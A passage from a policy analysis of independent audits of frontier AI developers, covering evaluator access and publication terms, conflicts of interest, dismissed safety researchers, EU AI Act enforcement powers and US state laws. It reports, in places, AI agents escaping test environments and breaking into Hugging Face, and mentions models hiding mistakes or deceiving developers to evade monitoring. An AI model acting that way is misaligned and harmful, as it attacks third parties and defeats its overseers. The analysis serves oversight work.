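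The AI Office is still asking what the terms should be. For an online workshop in January 2027, it wants proposals on access to unreleased models, training data and incident records, including whether access should be continuous or for a fixed period. It also asks how evaluators could widen the scope partway through and who would settle a dispute about it. In the Hugging Face investigation, the researchers got the fuller data because OpenAI agreed to provide it, and they would have had no obvious remedy if it had refused.

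### More evidence than anyone can read

Three people working for six days is 18 person-days. Apollo is sending six people for four months, or roughly 500 person-days. Even that wouldn't be enough to read everything in a large incident. Many of the Hugging Face transcripts had several million tokens. If each had only one million, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read one. Three people working full-time would need more than ten years to read all 1,300.

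Wijk and colleagues therefore had AI agents do much of the reading. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also taken part in the incident. It made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. They found no case of it lying in its analysis but couldn't rule this out. An auditor in this position would do better to repeat part of the analysis with another company's model, though the developer would have to let the auditor send confidential records to that model or run it on site.

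METR has acknowledged that a full investigation of an incident, including its causes in training, could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. It thinks narrower investigations can give the public the basic facts sooner. That is a good reason to do a narrow one first, as long as nobody presents it as a full investigation.

### Who decides what to publish

Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two people familiar with the negotiations who said both companies were seeking strict control over publication as recently as 5 October. One source said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

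Both companies disputed at least part of the account. Anthropic said the account didn't describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. But with new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports. Its first embedded evaluator will be Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

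OpenAI's terms for outside evaluators have varied. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes another assessment by METR and Redwood in the same summer, on stricter terms than the Hugging Face investigation. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms for Apollo.

| Assessment | People and time | What the outsiders can publish |
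|---|---|---|
| Monitoring pilot, July to August | Two people, three weeks | A broad summary of a 61-page private report; they could not independently disclose redactions |
| Hugging Face investigation, July to August | Three people, six days | A detailed report with redactions, and a statement on whether these mattered |
| Apollo, from November | Six people, four months | Two reports, with an explanation of how redactions affect the conclusions |

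Developers reasonably fear leaks to rivals, but the information they want to keep secret may also be the evidence for an evaluator's finding. Suppose an evaluator finds that a particular reward in training taught a model to hide its mistakes. The developer could fairly call the reward a trade secret, but readers can't judge whether the finding is right without knowing what the reward was.

Apollo's terms deal with part of this. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove evidence for confidentiality, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers how much the missing evidence weakens its case. But the terms don't provide for anyone independent to judge whether a confidentiality claim is genuine. A regulator or an agreed arbitrator who could read the full version would be better placed to judge this than either side.

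### Payment and goodwill

Evaluators sign contracts with the companies they assess. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind two new state laws on AI auditors, sees this as a possible conflict of interest. One law sets standards for organisations that employ evaluators and the other creates a register (Jefferson Public Radio, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, 2026). Accountants also take fees from the companies they audit, so payment alone doesn't disqualify an evaluator. The AI Evaluator Forum would prohibit any payment or reward that depends on the findings, which would remove the most obvious conflict.

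METR goes further and takes no payment for assessments such as the Hugging Face investigation. It did accept free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 over the six days. The credits went on analysing OpenAI's own data, so it would be odd to regard them as a bribe. But METR could hardly have covered so many transcripts without them, which means OpenAI, the company under investigation, in effect set the size of the budget.

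An evaluator that takes no fees has to find money elsewhere. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that the Forum's conflict-of-interest standard, AEF-1, lets donors have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He argues that it also fails to cover recent employment, past consulting or a pending job offer from the company under assessment. Apollo Research bars anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from evaluating it. Such a rule works well for shares, which people can declare or sell, but is harder to apply to an evaluator's hope of a future job.

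Bak-Coleman's most serious complaint is that AEF-1 can't stop a company from using future access to influence a current evaluation. Wijk and colleagues admit that a related pressure affected some of their decisions in drafting, editing and agreeing on redactions. They knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. They stand by their substantive conclusions, and there is no particular reason to doubt them, but the next team may be less scrupulous or less willing to admit to the pressure.

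A public body that collected fees from developers, chose the auditors and assigned them to companies would weaken both kinds of dependence. Until one exists, auditors who don't need the developer's permission are a useful check. Goyal and colleagues contrast a small group of embedded evaluators with extensive access with a larger body of outside auditors who see less but are more independent. If the embedded team reported no problem but outsiders with ordinary accounts kept finding one, the disagreement would be worth investigating.

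### A small pool of evaluators

The same few organisations keep appearing. METR and Redwood carried out the monitoring pilot and the Hugging Face investigation in overlapping weeks, and METR is also one of the four assessors OpenAI chose in November.

Rules meant to protect secrets or independence could make the shortage worse. According to Reuters, one measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The AI Office is asking about cooling-off periods and rotating individual evaluators. Suppose five developers each want three four-month assessments a year, each by a team of six. Five teams, or 30 people, could do all the work. If every team had to change companies after each assessment and wait four months in between, the same work would take 60 people.

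While they wait, evaluators could do other useful work, such as designing tests or studying released models. But training more people is difficult when much of the experience is confidential. The AI Office asks how it could take an evaluator's non-public work into account when judging a track record. If it can't, developers will probably keep choosing the organisations they already know.

### Employees who are afraid to talk

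Auditors learn about abandoned tests and mislabelled training runs largely from staff. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *The Wall Street Journal*, which first reported the dismissals, cited people familiar with the matter as saying that the company accused the researchers of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

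Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He said OpenAI told him orally that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. In a joint letter reported in Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three fired researchers warned that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak.

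OpenAI gave a very different account in a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. It published no details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

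The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. People who work closely with outside investigators have more opportunities to share too much, but they are also the people a company would remove if it wanted less outside scrutiny. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI did sign an agreement with METR the following month, though for a narrower assessment than METR had proposed.

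The effect on other employees may be much the same whichever account is true. An employee who has seen three colleagues lose their jobs, and can't find out exactly what they did, has good reason to say as little as possible to an auditor.

OpenAI's terms for Apollo may add to this caution. Apollo can speak freely only with staff OpenAI has approved, and if anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other people. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Requiring confirmation protects readers from office rumours. But to ask for it, Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it has heard, and with a short list of approved staff, the company might easily guess who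 said it. Employees would be safer if OpenAI gave them written rules on what they may tell an assessor, and let assessors pass on concerns to someone outside the company without naming the source.

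## Legal powers to obtain evidence

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose AI models, test the models itself and fine companies that don't cooperate. OpenAI ruled out some questions before METR and Redwood began investigating the Hugging Face break-in, but it can't do that with the Commission. By early December, the Commission had sent requests for information and, as far as the public record shows, taken no further action.

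### What the Commission can demand

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission ask a provider for the documentation the Act already requires it to keep, and for any other information needed to assess compliance. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, list the information wanted, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before the request is sent.

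The Commission's power to request information under Article 91 of the EU AI Act is probably the most useful for checking compute and data. The required documentation includes the training compute figure and the private file on data provenance, and the Commission could ask for the logs, invoices and dataset inventories behind them. It could also ask for unpublished test results. But the provider still decides which files meet the request. Article 91 applies only to the model's provider, so the Commission can't use it to demand records from a cloud supplier and would have to ask the provider for any copies it holds.

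Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can do this when the answers to its requests aren't enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks from a model classified as posing them. The Commission can request access through an application programming interface (API) or "further appropriate technical means", including source code.

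The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) clarifies much of what that wording left open. The Commission may request the model's weights, access to the machines that host it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it. It can ask for access to everything the provider's employees can access. It can also set a minimum connection speed, so a provider can't comply by offering access too slow for thousands of tests.

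The Commission may also require a provider to switch off any logging that would record the evaluators' activity. This protects private test questions and makes it harder for a dishonest developer to recognise the evaluators and substitute prepared answers for the model's own. The Commission could rule out such substitution by running the model's weights on its own machines.

The access rules cover the model and the systems around it but don't mention training data or the logs of past training runs, so the Commission would probably have to get those through Article 91. Articles 91 to 93 also don't provide for searching a developer's offices or interviewing its staff. The AI Office does have those powers over some AI systems, including those built by the same company as the underlying model, according to Mondaq's guide to the first requests. An investigation of ChatGPT as a product might therefore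 obtain evidence that an investigation of the model behind it couldn't, although the inspectors would have to limit their inquiries to the product.

Under Article 93, the Commission can then request that a provider take measures to comply with the documentation and copyright duties, which would include publishing a missing training-data summary. If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can request measures to reduce that risk. It can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider of a systemic-risk model may offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make these binding.

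Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, ignores a request, supplies misleading information, refuses access or fails to carry out a requested measure. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million.

| Power | Compute | Data | Capability |
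|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | The declared total, and the logs and invoices behind it | The private provenance file, licences and inventories | Test plans, internal results and incident records |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | The number of parameters, but little about the training run | Traces in the model, such as memorised text | Direct tests, including tests of the weights |
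| Measures (Article 93) | Corrected documentation | Corrected documentation or a missing public summary | No new test results, but restrictions on a dangerous model |
| Fines (Article 101) | A penalty for a false figure | A penalty for a false inventory | A penalty for refusing access or hiding results |

Refusing a request for documents carries the same maximum fine as the offence the documents might reveal, so a company with something serious to hide could conceivably prefer to refuse. This would be a considerable risk, because the Commission could still pursue the company for other breaches and restrict its model.

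Fining a company also takes time, because the Commission must first send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. But if a likely breach threatens serious damage to health or safety, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, and may keep the model off the market.

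Legal powers to obtain evidence are harder to use on older models. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that providers of models released before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but that can't be right because Borak (2026) reported on 26 August that a Commission spokesman said the requests had gone to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for digital policy, published that weekend.

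In one set of requests, on safety, the AI Office asked how companies secured their models, whether independent outsiders had evaluated the models, and how the companies monitored them after release. The Commission hasn't published a list of recipients. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, some providers didn't get these questions because they were already in close dialogue with the Commission.

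The other set of requests went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published training-data summaries and, according to Mondaq, hadn't taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The requests were for the missing summaries and an account of how the companies complied with copyright law. More than three months later, dozens of models still lacked a summary, though nobody outside the Commission can say how many of their developers had received a request.

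Companies had to answer the AI Office's letters, although Mätzler reports that these were headed "Simple request for information", which could suggest that replying was optional. For certain AI systems, EU law distinguishes a simple request, which a company may ignore, from one that the Commission makes by formal decision. Under Article 91, which contains no such distinction for models, the provider "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply.

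### Further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

In early November, Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the AI Office had sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic the previous Friday, 6 November. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* reports that the office wanted to know how many times their models had escaped from test environments, which models were responsible and which incidents had happened in Europe. (A Bloomberg report puts the Commission's contact with the companies in October, but Virkkunen's account is more direct.)

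Her explanation shows that a reporting duty can achieve little on its own. She said the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. A fine for hiding an incident won't help much if the company hasn't noticed it, so the Commission also has reason to ask how a company searches its logs.

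The two companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. Bloomberg's sources expected formal investigations to open in December or January. The Commission's spokesman confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the answers, as Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* reports. By early December there was no public sign of an evaluation under Article 92, a binding order or a fine. In September, however, the spokesman had warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as quoted by Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

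Any investigation will have to address whether the Act covers the break-ins, which happened during internal tests. The Act exempts some research and development before a model goes on sale, and the companies could argue that the tests qualify. The Commission could reply that Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks from developing them, as well as from selling them. The Commission's argument seems stronger for a company that already sells such a model in the EU, but no court has ruled on the question. The answer matters to auditors because much of the evidence they most want concerns models that nobody outside the company can use yet.

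### A duty to bring in outsiders

Companies that sign the Code of Practice agree to test their systemic-risk models and to have adequately qualified, independent external evaluators test them too, so the Commission doesn't have to do all the testing itself. Virkkunen describes outside testing as an obligation under the AI Act, but the details are in the Code, which is voluntary. A company that doesn't sign has to show in another way that it meets the Act's requirements.

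The Code lets a company skip outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The second is when the company searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, but couldn't appoint one. In the second case, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

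Both exceptions are reasonable but depend heavily on the company's own judgement. A developer may decide that a new model is "similarly safe" using the same internal tests that an outsider was supposed to check. The second exception could become common if demand for evaluators grows faster than supply. An auditor should therefore ask for records of the company's search for evaluators, including which applicants it rejected and why.

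The company also chooses its evaluators, and the AI Office is developing a scoring system to assess whether they are qualified and independent. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations at an online workshop in July, and published its conclusions in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* on 21 October. Evaluators would need expertise in the relevant risk and skill in testing models, and would have to be free from the provider's managerial, financial and operational influence. Participants suggested clearer criteria for financial and management independence. The AI Office says its views may still change.

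A score could be useful if it rates competence and independence separately. Goodfire, for example, might deserve a high mark for its knowledge of how models work internally and a lower one for independence, since it will help OpenAI improve its models. The AI Office will also have to decide how to treat help in kind, such as the free model credits that METR accepted for the Hugging Face investigation.

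The Commission has separate rules for experts it appoints itself. It can advertise for them, keep a standing list or appoint members of its scientific panel directly. It must consider shared ownership, staff or resources, and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. All four organisations that OpenAI chose in November would have such a contract to declare. The rule doesn't automatically exclude them. A strict ban could remove many of the people who know most about testing frontier models.

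### American states and Congress

The United States has no direct equivalent of Articles 91 and 92 for frontier models. California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but defines these narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts if it results in death or bodily injury. The definition also includes harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases where a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

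About 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face break-in, a real attack on another company, but nobody appears to have died or been injured. Unless the agents' behaviour met the last part of the definition, OpenAI may have had no duty to report it under SB 53. That would be a gap for auditors, because an incident that harmed nobody can be just as informative as one that did.

SB 53 doesn't require an independent audit, provide for anyone to appoint an auditor, or guarantee an auditor access. Large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments and state how far third-party evaluators took part, so readers can at least find out whether any did.

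Illinois goes further with SB 315, which requires annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor could reconcile a year's computing records or check whether the company had kept its provenance files in order. Capability is harder to audit annually because a developer may release several models between audits. The audits will also be much more useful if the auditor can demand logs and interview staff instead of relying on documents the company selects, and more useful still if the public can read the conclusions.

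California's two laws on evaluators' standards and registration, SB 813 and AB 1405, should make it easier to find a competent auditor and expose a bad one. But registration doesn't give an auditor the right to see a developer's training logs.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is still a bill in Congress, so auditors can't use it to obtain evidence. For now, federal testers at CAISI work under voluntary agreements. In *Scaling Laws*, a podcast by Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026), Miles Brundage, who runs an institute that promotes independent AI audits, discusses the weaknesses of SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act and argues for auditing whole organisations instead of individual models. He also discusses pressure from insurers, large customers and investors. An insurer can put strong pressure on a company by refusing to cover it without an audit. This doesn't require a new law, but the insurer will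 mainly ask about risks that could cost it money.

### Compulsion and cooperation

The best argument for legal powers is that a developer can't simply decline an inconvenient question. The Commission could ask OpenAI about all three subjects that the Hugging Face agreement excluded, including how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI could face a fine for a misleading answer, a protection that METR and Redwood did not have.

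Companies also seem to respond to the prospect of enforcement. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found in March 2026 that OpenAI, Google and xAI had still published no training-data summaries. All three had published them by the end of the year, by which time the Commission could impose fines. The timing doesn't prove that the threat of fines caused this, but the duty had achieved very little during a year without enforcement.

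The argument for voluntary arrangements is mostly practical. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations without any power to compel access, while the Commission, which has that power, had announced none. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation to increase the number supervising general-purpose models to at least 160 by 2030. The two figures may not cover the same jobs, but the gap is large. An assignment the size of Apollo's at OpenAI, which took six people, would occupy 15% of a safety staff of 40.

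The Commission also needs a secure place to test models. In September it was still building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Until they are ready, it would be unwise to demand the weights of a model that can break into well-protected systems, even if the law allows it. The Commission could work on the developer's premises or hire experts with suitable facilities, but the first option would make it more dependent on the companies it regulates, and the second on the same small pool of evaluators.

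Compulsion may also make companies less open. Engineers who would explain a strange result to a visiting researcher may leave the answer to lawyers when a fine is possible. Compulsion also creates diplomatic problems, since President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. A developer could also keep its best model out of the EU, which would make evidence about that model harder to obtain.

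The Commission's FAQ on *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes informal compliance dialogues as a "first tool of choice", with formal powers for cases where dialogue isn't enough. This order is sensible as long as companies believe the Commission will use its formal powers when dialogue fails. If the Commission accepts incomplete answers for too long because it lacks the staff to challenge them, its dialogues will differ little from voluntary agreements.

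For now, the Commission has more reason to rely on outside evaluators for capability tests than for compute and data records. The records already exist, and a small team with legal authority can demand them, compare them and ask about the gaps. A serious capability test takes specialists, weeks of work and a secure place to run the model.

The Commission could use its powers to improve those evaluations without running them itself. It can require a company to produce the evaluators' unpublished reports, explain redactions and identify tests that the company stopped. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which let an employee report a mislabelled training run without going through a list of approved contacts. Much of this evidence will remain confidential because the Commission has to protect business secrets, so the public may learn only that a regulator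 has seen it.
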